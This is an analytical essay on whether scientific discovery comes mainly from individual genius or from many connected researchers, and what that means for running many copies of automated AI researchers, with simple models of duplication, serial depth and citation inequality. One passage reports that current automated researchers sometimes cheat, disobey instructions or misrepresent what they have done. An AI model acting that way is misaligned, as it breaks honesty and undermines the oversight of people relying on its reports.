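# Individual insight or distributed accumulation: where discoveries come from, and what that implies for running many AI researchers in parallel

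## The two models of discovery and why automated researchers raise the question again

Historians, sociologists and economists have long disagreed about where scientific discoveries come from. In the individual insight model, the rate of breakthroughs depends mainly on how good the few best researchers are. In the distributed accumulation model, it depends mainly on how many researchers there are, how varied they are, and how well they share results. On this second view, a connected community becomes ready for a breakthrough, and who gets the credit is partly an accident.

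The two models are the ends of a range, and few authors fully accept either. The open question is whether a field would gain more from one better researcher or from many more ordinary ones. For most of history nobody could choose between these, because exceptional people cannot be copied and ordinary researchers take decades to train. AI companies are now building automated AI researchers, which are AI systems that carry out AI research tasks, from choosing a question to interpreting results, with little or no human help. Because such a system is software, a company that has one can run thousands or millions of copies at once if it has the computing power. How much the company gains by doing so depends a great deal on which model is closer to the truth.

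### Darwin and Wallace, read both ways

In June 1858 Charles Darwin received a manuscript from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago. It set out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had sketched in 1842 but never published. "I never saw a more striking coincidence," Darwin wrote to Charles Lyell on 18 June, adding that even Wallace's terms matched his own chapter headings. The Linda Hall Library recounts that the Linnean Society of London heard papers from both men on 1 July. Sociologists call this a multiple, a discovery that two or more researchers make independently at about the same time.

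This is close to a textbook case for the accumulation model. As Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) point out in *Innovation in the collective brain*, Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had travelled widely among islands. These shared influences led them to the same theory, which would have reached print at about the same date without Darwin. *Vestiges* cannot have helped Darwin to the idea, however, because it came out in 1844, two years after his first sketch. That objection does not apply to Malthus's essays or the island travel.

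A defender of the insight model can argue from the same facts. Many people had read Malthus and many naturalists had sailed among islands, but very few of them thought of natural selection. Darwin had the idea sixteen years before Wallace's manuscript arrived. The idea was also the smaller part of the work. Darwin told Lyell that his book would keep its value because "all the labour consists in the application of the theory", and Wallace had not done that labour in his short paper.

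Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that a multiple discovery shows who succeeded but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many scientists, of what ability, a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. That number would be useful to anyone planning to run a million AI researchers.

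### From hereditary genius to the collective brain

Francis Galton gave the best-known Victorian statement of the insight model in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He traced the families of eminent judges, commanders, writers and men of science, and concluded that exceptional ability passes from parent to child. If he was right, a society's supply of great discoverers depends on who is born, and better organisation can do little about a shortage. But a judge's son had tutors and introductions as well as any talent he inherited, and family trees alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

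Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, started from the opposite side, with records of multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In 1961 he had even proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). But he also called the choice between heroic and environmental theories a "false disjunction". He described a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, but who is equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent".

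The question then becomes how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one genius, not whether genius is different in kind. It would be practical to replace a genius with thirty researchers, but not with ten million. Merton also thought that funders were too quick to see duplicated work as waste. A second team adds little on routine problems, but on hard ones it raises the chance that anyone succeeds, and a discovery made more than once is less likely to go unnoticed. He wanted to know when adding another team stops making a difference, and admitted that he had barely formulated the problem.

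Muthukrishna and Henrich stand nearer the accumulation end. In their theory a society works as a "collective brain", and an innovation no more needs a heroic genius than a thought needs a particular neuron. New ideas have three main sources:

- Serendipity, as when Charles Goodyear accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove and found that it toughened. He already knew about the rubber industry's troubles from a company in Roxbury, so the luck fell on someone able to recognise it.
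- Recombination, where ideas that had been apart meet in one head. On this account multiples are unsurprising, because people with the same elements to hand will often combine them the same way.
- Incremental improvement. At least 22 inventors had made incandescent bulbs before Edison and Swan.

The two authors concede that they selected these cases, and that nobody had measured what share of a random set of innovations came from each source.

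Three drivers then set the rate: sociality (how many people each learner can learn from), transmission fidelity (how accurately people copy one another) and cultural variance (how widely their ideas and results differ). An earlier model of Henrich's shows how they fit together. Each learner picks the most skilled person within reach and tries to copy that skill. Most fall short, by an average amount α. The results scatter, with a spread β, so a few learners overshoot, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next generation. Henrich used a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, and for that curve the best of N learners lands on average β ln N above the mean learner. Skill therefore rises from one generation to the next only if

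β ln N > α

N enters this inequality through a logarithm, so going from ten learners to a hundred helps exactly as much as going from 100,000 to a million. β multiplies that logarithm, so if every learner draws the same inference, β is zero and population size makes no difference. This is a problem for a plan to run a million copies of one AI system, unless the copies can be made to differ. The model describes skills passing between generations of craftsmen, so it is a hint about the shape of the returns, not an estimate for a laboratory.

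The drivers also interfere with each other. Work on networks suggests that too much connection can reduce variance, because everybody copies the same leaders. Muthukrishna and Henrich think human societies are so sparsely connected that they will probably keep benefiting from more contact. Their reasoning doesn't apply to AI agents, which can all read the same shared memory from the start.

Individual ability still matters in the theory. In the authors' simulations of human evolution, cumulative culture is more likely to take off among ancestors who were already good at learning on their own. In LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna had "no doubt" that people's raw skills vary, but thought that exposure to new ideas explained more of the difference between Steve Jobs and everybody else.

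### The dispute enters AI forecasting

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, quotes the passage. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual. The argument follows easily if a sufficiently clever individual can design machines, but if the work takes an industry, the machine would have to surpass the whole industry rather than any one engineer.

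The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that gap in blog posts in late 2008 and a live debate in 2011, both collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The formal question was whether one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but Hanson said the dispute centred on where innovation comes from. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep insights, adds them to published science, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

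Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, by the time Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few missing insights explained this. He wrote that tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

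By 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson had narrowed their disagreement to whether a mind is powerful because of its architecture, meaning a few design principles, or its content, meaning the mass of things it knows. Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights, each on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." His main evidence was the chimpanzee, which has almost the same brain areas as a human but plays no part in science. He concluded that a small change in architecture had mattered more than millions of years of accumulated content. Hanson replied that the change may have been the ability to pass on culture, in which case the example supports accumulation. The basement scenario also requires that more such changes remain to be found, which is a lot to assume from one example. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because of everything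 in it, and argued that a better street plan in the desert would not draw many people away.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky said that a machine running the brain's algorithm a million times faster would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds. Hanson pointed out that fast computers had existed for decades without greatly changing economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not the brain's algorithm.

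Neither historical case is strong evidence for either model. Yudkowsky and Hanson could each cite the chimpanzee case in support of his own view, and Engelbart was building tools for human researchers, whereas an automated researcher replaces them. The two men's views were also closer than the slogans suggest. Yudkowsky's basement team would start from everyone else's published work, and Hanson granted a small chance that Yudkowsky was right. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson himself expected human brains to be emulated in software and cheaply copied, which would produce very large numbers of workers.

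François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, attacked Good's argument in 2017, in the essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence depends on its situation, that the environment is the present bottleneck, and that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation. Chollet also argued that people of extreme intelligence do not achieve equally extreme results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples count against Chollet's claim, but, as with the Darwin story, nobody has counted the equally gifted people who discovered nothing. If intelligence resides in civilisation, a large population of AI systems that share results might begin to form a civilisation of its own, and Chollet's premises would then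 no longer rule out an intelligence explosion.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of a single, titanic mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion was the appearance of a new social unit of thought. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though the scribes who kept them did not understand what it did for the economy. The next step in their sequence is a population of AI agents that work alongside humans and can split into copies, hand out subtasks and recombine the results.

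Their most concrete evidence comes from inside single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in their written reasoning, with distinct perspectives that question and check each other. Training that rewards only correct answers increases this behaviour, and amplifying it improves accuracy on hard problems. This finding is an uncertain guide to large populations, because a model that can hold the debate internally may have less need of other models. The historical sequence is also an argument by analogy, and it leaves open how much of each stage was due to abler individual brains. The essay also acknowledges that almost none of a century's research on teams and organisations has been applied to AI reasoning.

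### What automated AI researchers do in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the AI share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and in some situations they are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But they sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or misrepresent what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

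### Five meanings of "more researchers"

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies currently employ thousands. "More researchers" can mean several things, and the two models of discovery imply different rankings of them.

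| What increases | What it means | Individual insight model | Distributed accumulation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | The same system runs many times at once | Small gain, unless the system already rivals the best researchers | Large gain, if the copies differ and share results |
| Faster copies | Each copy takes less time over each step | Large gain for an excellent researcher, small for a mediocre one | Moderate gain, mainly from results circulating sooner |
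| Better copies | Each copy reasons and judges better | The largest gain | Useful, but numbers can partly replace it |
| More varied copies | Copies differ in knowledge, training or approach | Small gain, except where it produces a few outstanding ones | Among the largest gains |
| Better connected copies | Copies find, trust and build on each other's results | Small gain | Among the largest gains |

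"Better" includes research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments. An insight theorist would argue that most of the value comes from taste, because a thousand competent workers on the wrong question make no progress.

In the insight model, human discovery is limited because great researchers are rare and nobody can make more of them. But if an AI system reached von Neumann's level, its owner could run as many copies as the hardware allowed. Even someone who strictly believed that discoveries come from individual genius might then expect a great deal from running many of them, though it would be unclear whether the second thousand copies had any ideas that the first thousand lacked.

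Adding researchers is also different from making one researcher faster, though the two are easy to confuse because ten researchers supply the same hours of thought as one who works ten times faster. The difference matters when a problem has great serial depth, meaning many steps that must be done one after another because each needs the result of the last. Only the faster researcher finishes these steps sooner, and even then the thinking may not be the slow part. A large training run can take three months or more, however quickly the agents think.

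Chan and colleagues describe the coming workforce as "larger, smarter, and faster", which covers three of the five rows. The phrase omits variety and connection, which account for most of the gain in the accumulation model, although they also warn that additional researchers might duplicate each other's efforts.

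## Simple models of what more researchers add

The four small algebraic models below show what each of the two accounts of discovery would imply for a larger research workforce, but they can't establish which account is right. They cover the quality of a field's best researcher, duplicated work, steps that have to come in order, and skills that pass between generations. All four leave out a great deal, and their worked numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

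### The best of N

Even if progress depended only on a field's best member, more people would help, because the best of a million is probably better than the best of a thousand. How much better depends on how widely skill varies.

A common assumption is that research skill is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape appears when several separate abilities multiply together, an argument that Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies to researchers' pay. If the median researcher has skill 1, someone z standard deviations above the middle of the curve has

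skill = e^(σz)

where σ, the log spread, sets how unequal researchers are. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, puts the research taste of a one-in-a-thousand researcher at 3.7 times the median. One in a thousand is 3.09 standard deviations up, so σ = ln 3.7 / 3.09, or about 0.42. One in a million is 4.75 standard deviations up, which gives a skill of about 7.5. A pool a thousand times larger therefore only doubles the skill of its best member.

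The total skill in the pool has meanwhile grown a thousandfold. We should expect a doubling from the larger pool if only the best person counts, and a factor of a thousand if everybody's contribution adds up.

The doubling depends on the lognormal curve. If the share of researchers above a given skill were instead inversely proportional to the square of that skill, the best member of a pool a thousand times larger would be about 32 times better. The 3.7 is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

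Pay exaggerates differences in skill when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker people cannot replace one strong one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds, yet few people remember who came second. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers at frontier labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc, but the differences in skill may be smaller.

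Epoch AI argues that weaker AI researchers cannot replace stronger ones because labs have only enough computing power for a limited number of experiments. Its example is a lab that runs ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all get the same two insights. The superstar outperforms a group of them only because the example assumes they think alike. If each very good researcher instead had an independent two-in-ten chance of getting an insight from each experiment, two of them together would get insights from 3.6 of the ten on average, more than the superstar's three.

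Identical copies of an AI system are equally capable, but their results vary from run to run, so a lab can run the same task a thousand times and keep the best result. That helps only if the lab can tell which result is best, and this judgement is a large part of research taste.

### Duplicated work

Adding up each researcher's contribution overestimates what they discover together, because researchers often find the same thing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. Two factories make twice as many goods as one, but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

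Imagine a fixed pool of findable ideas, all equally easy, and researchers who search it independently. Let μ be the average number of times that somebody discovers each idea, so that doubling the workforce doubles μ. The number of discoveries of any one idea then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events, which historians can check against records of multiples. The chance that everybody misses a given idea is e^(−μ), so

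share found = 1 − e^(−μ)

With μ = 1, the researchers find 63% of the ideas, and 37% of their discoveries are repeats. With ten times as many researchers, μ is 10, and they find nearly 100% of the ideas, but 90% of their discoveries are repeats. The number of different results is only 1.6 times as large. Some repetition is still useful, because going from μ = 1 to μ = 3 raises the share of ideas found from 63% to 95%. This is Merton's case for letting several teams attack the same hard problem.

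Real ideas differ in difficulty. A gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves, can describe this: when its shape parameter k is small, a few ideas are very easy to find and most are hard. Averaging the chance of a miss over that curve gives

share found = 1 − (1 + μ/k)^(−k)

With k = 0.5, the researchers find about 42% of the ideas at μ = 1 and about 78% at μ = 10. Duplication is worse at first because everybody finds the easy ideas, but more ideas are left to find later. At μ = 10, about one discovery in 96 is new, compared with one in 22,000 when all ideas are equally easy. A very large workforce is therefore worth more on a problem with a long tail of hard ideas, if it can find them at all.

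AI agents may not be able to. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the upper branches. Humans can eventually find any idea, and agents can find only a share h of them:

ideas remaining = h · e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find ideas. Suppose that agents can reach only 60% of the ideas but search five times as fast as humans for the same money. On a budget that lets humans alone find 18% of the ideas, agents alone find 38%. With five times that budget, humans find 63% and agents find 60%. With ten times the original budget, humans find 86% and agents still find 60%.

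Cunningham and Shetty say that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. They loosely estimated that in March 2026 agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied optimisation problem. Newer systems can add more. In this model, more copies of the old system cannot find the remaining ideas, which require a better system or human effort.

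All these formulas assume a fixed pool of ideas, whereas real discoveries open up new questions, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge but leave out. Suppose every discovery opens one new idea, so the pool never shrinks. A workforce that makes an average of ten discoveries per idea before anyone publishes finds about one pool's worth of ideas. If it instead works in ten rounds at μ = 1, publishing after each and skipping whatever is already known, it finds 63% of a full pool each time, or 6.3 pools in all, for the same effort. But the rounds have to happen in order, because adding researchers to the first round can't uncover ideas that only become visible in the second.

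### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's formula, which comes from computer engineering, puts a number on the cost of serial depth. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, and N workers divide the rest perfectly between them, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the job is sequential (s = 0.1), ten researchers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and a million finish just under ten times as fast. The limit is 1/s, however many researchers are added. Halving the sequential part of the job would raise the limit to 20.

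AI research has a sequential part because a training run contains many computations that need the results of earlier ones. Trammell points out that more chips allow more runs at once, but a single run gets shorter only with better technology, such as faster chips. A lab also can't try everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on the last set of results.

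*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies a similar argument to AI systems that improve their own successors. The important quantity is the physical time that each turn of the feedback loop takes. Accelerating growth would probably end when that time could not get any shorter.

Amdahl's formula describes one job of fixed size, so it is too pessimistic about a whole field. A thousand groups can run a thousand different projects at once and finish them all on the same day. Serial depth limits how soon a particular result arrives, but not how many results there are. But the formula leaves out the effort of dividing the work and combining the results, so it is probably too optimistic about a single project.

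### Learning from the best

The models so far treat skill as fixed. In Henrich's model of imitation, introduced earlier, it can grow. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built it to explain why Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where β and N are the spread among the copies and the number of learners, as before, and α is now the gap between the best person's skill and the most common copy of it, not the average one. The constant 0.577 makes up the difference. Skill grows only if N is above a critical population:

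N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill that is hard to copy, with α = 8.5 and β = 1, has a critical population of about 2,800. Average skill rises by 0.37 per generation among 4,000 learners and falls by about 1.0 among 1,000. A simpler skill, with α = 5 and the same β, has a critical population of only 83, so it improves in both groups. A shrinking population therefore falls below the critical size for its most complex skills first.

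Progress in the model depends on exceptional individuals as well as a large population. If learners copied somebody at random instead of the best person, nothing would make up for their copying errors, and skill would fall however many learners there were. A genius in a small group helps only temporarily. If one of the 1,000 learners raises the best level by 5, everybody gains by copying that person, but the group then loses about 1.0 in each generation, and the gain is gone after five generations. A group of 4,000 would have kept the gain and added to it.

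Most of Henrich's exceptional individuals, however, are people whose errors or experiments happened to turn out well. They need not be geniuses, and next time the best person may be somebody else. A supporter of the accumulation model can therefore reasonably claim that this model supports their view, even though all the progress in it passes through one person at a time. Population size also matters more here than in best-of-N, because a larger pool adds to growth in every generation instead of producing a better researcher just once.

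The spread β matters even more. Halving it to 0.5, with α still at 8.5, raises the critical population from about 2,800 to about 13.6 million. AI agents can pass on code and written results exactly, which brings α close to zero and removes the danger of losing skills. But exact copying can remove β too. *Model 9*, an online tutorial that simulates Henrich's model, dismisses perfect copying as uninteresting. With perfect copying, everybody would match the best person and then stay at that level.

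The model also assumes that learners can see who is best. That is easy enough with arrows or fishing nets, but in research it can take years to find out who was right.

### One exponent for all the losses

Forecasters usually compress the losses from working in parallel into a single number, the parallel exponent λ:

effective effort = N^λ

A λ of 1 means no loss from working in parallel, and a λ of 0 means no gain from adding researchers. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers supply about 3.2 times the effective effort. A hundred times as many supply ten times the effort, about the same as making the existing researchers ten times faster.

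In this formula, every tenfold increase in researchers multiplies effort by the same factor, however many there are already. None of the four small models has this property. The table shows each model's gain from two successive tenfold increases and, in brackets, the λ that would produce the same gain.

| Model | Starting point | First tenfold increase | Second tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
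| Best of N, σ = 0.42 | 1,000 people | ×1.3 (0.12) | ×1.3 (0.10) |
| Duplication, equally easy ideas | μ = 0.1 | ×6.6 (0.82) | ×1.6 (0.20) |
| Duplication, k = 0.5 | μ = 0.1 | ×4.9 (0.69) | ×1.8 (0.27) |
| Serial depth, s = 0.1 | 1 researcher | ×5.3 (0.72) | ×1.7 (0.24) |
| Henrich, α = 8.5, β = 1 | 10,000 learners | ×2.8 (0.45) | ×1.6 (0.22) |
| N^λ with λ = 0.5 | any | ×3.2 (0.50) | ×3.2 (0.50) |

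The starting points are arbitrary, so comparing one model with another makes little sense. But λ falls from the first increase to the second in every model except the last, which assumes λ is constant. If real research behaves at all like this, an exponent that fits today's workforce will be too high for one a thousand times larger.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests one reason λ might fall. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could take the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to divide. The paper also explains why λ is hard to measure in the economy as a whole. If progress per person slows as a field adds people, the researchers may be getting in each other's way or the easy ideas may already have been found, and the totals look the same in either case.

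Trammell goes further and argues that a field has a parallelization ceiling, the most research effort it can use productively at one time with its existing tools and methods of coordination. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If λ is 0.5 and a field reaches its ceiling at 10,000 researchers, a million researchers supply an effective effort of 100 instead of 1,000.

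Better tools can raise the ceiling. A good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied where the ceiling lies. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents start duplicating work or getting in each other's way.

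### Hiring and copying

Estimates of λ from human history have a further problem because human workforces grow by hiring, and an employer who picks well hires the strongest candidates first and weaker ones later. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially as the research sector has grown, and argue that this explains a substantial part of the long decline in research productivity. They use a growth model to infer ability from earnings, so their result depends on how well pay tracks ability, and the superstar effect is a reason for caution about that.

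Under the lognormal curve from the best-of-N model, the top 1,000 of a million candidates average 4.2 times the median skill, and the top 100,000 average 2.1 times. Expanding the workforce from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore multiplies its total skill by only 51, before accounting for duplicated work. If a company could instead make 100,000 copies of the single best candidate, each would have 7.5 times the median skill, and their total skill would be 3.5 times that of the 100,000 hired researchers, though the copies would add no variety.

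People argued over this trade-off in the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post announced a paper, co-written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, defending the idea that AI could bring a period of very rapid technological progress. By default, the paper assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

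A commenter objected that running two AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two people, because people differ in their ideas, training and background, while each AI system is "an identical clone". The commenter also said OpenAI's results show accuracy rising only linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

The post's author replied that accuracy on one task was the wrong comparison, because the copies would be working on many tasks at once. The author then imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented machine learning researcher at a top lab, and asked whether n copies of her would contribute less than n newly hired engineers. The copies would start without new ideas or training, but engineers often retrain and come up with new ideas. Hiring draws from a fixed pool of talent, so new hires would be less and less talented compared with Ava. The author granted that proportional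 returns were not strictly a conceptual truth, but was confident that they would hold approximately.

The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies of Ava but not for a whole company. They argued that a large software firm staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots and biases entrenched throughout. They also doubted that five instances of ChatGPT would come up with research ideas five times as good as those from one.

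The Ava comparison is a good argument that copying beats hiring, but that is a weaker claim than the author needed. On the figures above, copies of the best candidate would come out ahead unless overlap made them less than about 29% as productive, for their skill, as the more varied hired team. The hired team's returns also fall steeply, though, so the copies could easily beat it and still fall far short of proportional returns. The point about retraining is better, because copies of Ava who had each spent a year in a different field would no longer share all their ideas, which would answer much of the groupthink objection.

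Whether copies of an AI system will diverge like this is an empirical question. Trammell thinks such copies are currently much less varied than human teams, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects this to change, because neural networks are far easier to reshape than brains, and further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

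There is some evidence of narrowness so far. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *PreScience* describes a benchmark in which AI models forecast who will write a paper together, what earlier work they will build on, what they will contribute and how much impact the paper will have. When the researchers chained these forecasts into a simulated year of AI research, the resulting papers were less diverse and less novel than those humans produced. But forecasting favours typical guesses, so agents that ran their own experiments and learned from different results might produce more varied work.

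## Citation records: how concentrated is scientific progress?

The best-of-N model depends on how unequal researchers are, and the largest record of that inequality is the scientific literature, which shows who wrote each paper and how often later papers cited it. It is evidence for the individual insight model if a few authors produce nearly all the important work, and for the distributed accumulation model if important papers draw on many minor ones. But citations are a poor measure of importance, and researchers disagree about how poor.

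### How many papers each author writes

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the authors in an index of chemistry papers and in a history of physics. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two papers and one with ten. About 60% of authors had written only one paper.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a rule of thumb that half of a field's papers come from a group the size of the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, that is 100 people. The rule probably exaggerates the concentration, because it agrees with Lotka's formula only if the most prolific author writes thousands of papers. If nobody writes more than 200, half of the papers under Lotka's formula come from about 550 of the 10,000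 authors.

That is still a small group, but these are counts of papers, and one good paper can matter more than fifty routine ones. Prolific authors often run large laboratories, so their totals include other people's work. Looking at whose work the important papers build on is a better test of the two models.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "fabulously mediocre" men. Sociologists use the term "Ortega hypothesis" for the idea that the best research could not succeed without a mass of minor contributions.

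The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They looked up the authors cited in papers by American university physicists. Most of those cited were already eminent, and even the less distinguished physicists mainly cited the elite. The Coles concluded that most physicists contributed little to progress, and that physics might advance as fast with fewer of them. But their sample was small and came from one discipline in one country.

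*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) repeated the test on about 868,000 papers from 2003 and their 9.8 million references. The researchers ranked the citing and cited papers by how many citations each received. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers and ordinary papers should cite middling work equally often. If progress depends on giants, as in Newton's remark about standing on their shoulders, highly cited papers should cite other highly cited papers more often than ordinary papers do.

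The results supported Newton's view in all four broad fields studied, strongly in the life and health sciences and much more weakly in the physical and social sciences. To check whether authors were simply citing papers that were already famous, the researchers repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how many citations they would eventually collect. The results hardly changed. This is a good check on the fame of the papers, but the people who wrote them could already have been famous.

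The test is weaker evidence against Ortega's claim than it looks. He claimed that top research needs minor work, which can be true even if top papers cite minor work less often than ordinary papers do. More than 80% of all references in the physical sciences, and more than 90% in the social sciences, went to papers outside the top 1%. Bornmann and colleagues also acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers went to middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have appeared without it.

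Reference lists also leave out many small contributions. Technicians rarely appear in them, nor do colleagues who tried an approach and told others it failed. When a good review covers two hundred small studies, later authors tend to cite the review instead of the studies. The studies then look useless, although the review is based almost entirely on them. Because of these omissions, the citation record probably makes science look more dependent on a few people than it is.

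### Luck and the Q factor

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the careers of thousands of scientists in seven disciplines and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

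Most scientists publish their most-cited paper within about 20 years of starting. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's papers, the timing stayed the same, so changes in how much people publish over a career are enough to explain it. They found no gradual improvement before the most-cited paper and no lasting rise after it.

This looks like pure luck, and the researchers tested that possibility. In their first model, every paper by every scientist draws its citations from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model could not reproduce how the citations of a scientist's best paper depend on the number and average impact of the others. They therefore added a personal factor:

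impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for every scientist. Q is how much the scientist makes of that potential, and it stays constant throughout a career.

Both factors are lognormal, and the fit gives a variance of 0.93 for the logarithm of p and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q. Q therefore explains only 18% of the variation between single papers, and luck explains the rest. But luck averages out over many papers. The typical scientist in the fit has about 28, which reduces the variance due to luck to 0.93/28, or about 0.03, so Q explains about 86% of the differences between scientists' average scores. The model therefore allows for lasting differences between scientists' records, which come mostly from Q, even though luck mostly determines which of a scientist's papers succeeds.

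The fitted numbers also give a rough answer to Merton's question of how many ordinary scientists are worth one genius. A scientist with a one-in-a-thousand Q has 4.1 times the median Q, close to the 3.7 that the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste. The number of median scientists needed to match this person depends on what they have to produce:

| What the group has to match | Median scientists needed |
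|---|---|
| Total citations | About 4 |
| Papers with at least 200 citations in ten years | About 100 |
| Papers with at least 1,000 citations in ten years | About 1,000 |

On the same figures, the top 10% of scientists by Q would write about 60% of the papers with at least 200 citations, and the top 1% would write about 18%. These estimates extrapolate into the tail of the curve, where the fit is not very good and implies only about half as many scientists with a 200-citation paper as the data contain. They suggest that the elite matter a great deal, but that most of the big successes still come from outside the top 1%.

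A company running millions of AI researchers could reach even the largest of these numbers, but only if the copies chose different projects, because each paper in the model has an independent draw of p.

The model also reveals little about research taste, even though p looks like a measure of it. Sinatra and colleagues found no correlation between Q and p, and concluded that scientists pick projects of random potential. But if somebody consistently chose better projects, all their papers would do better, and the model would assign them a higher Q. Q could reflect taste, technical skill, a good laboratory or a famous name. In *New study*, Northeastern's news report on the work, Sinatra said that Q was "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and might reflect where someone worked, or their gender.

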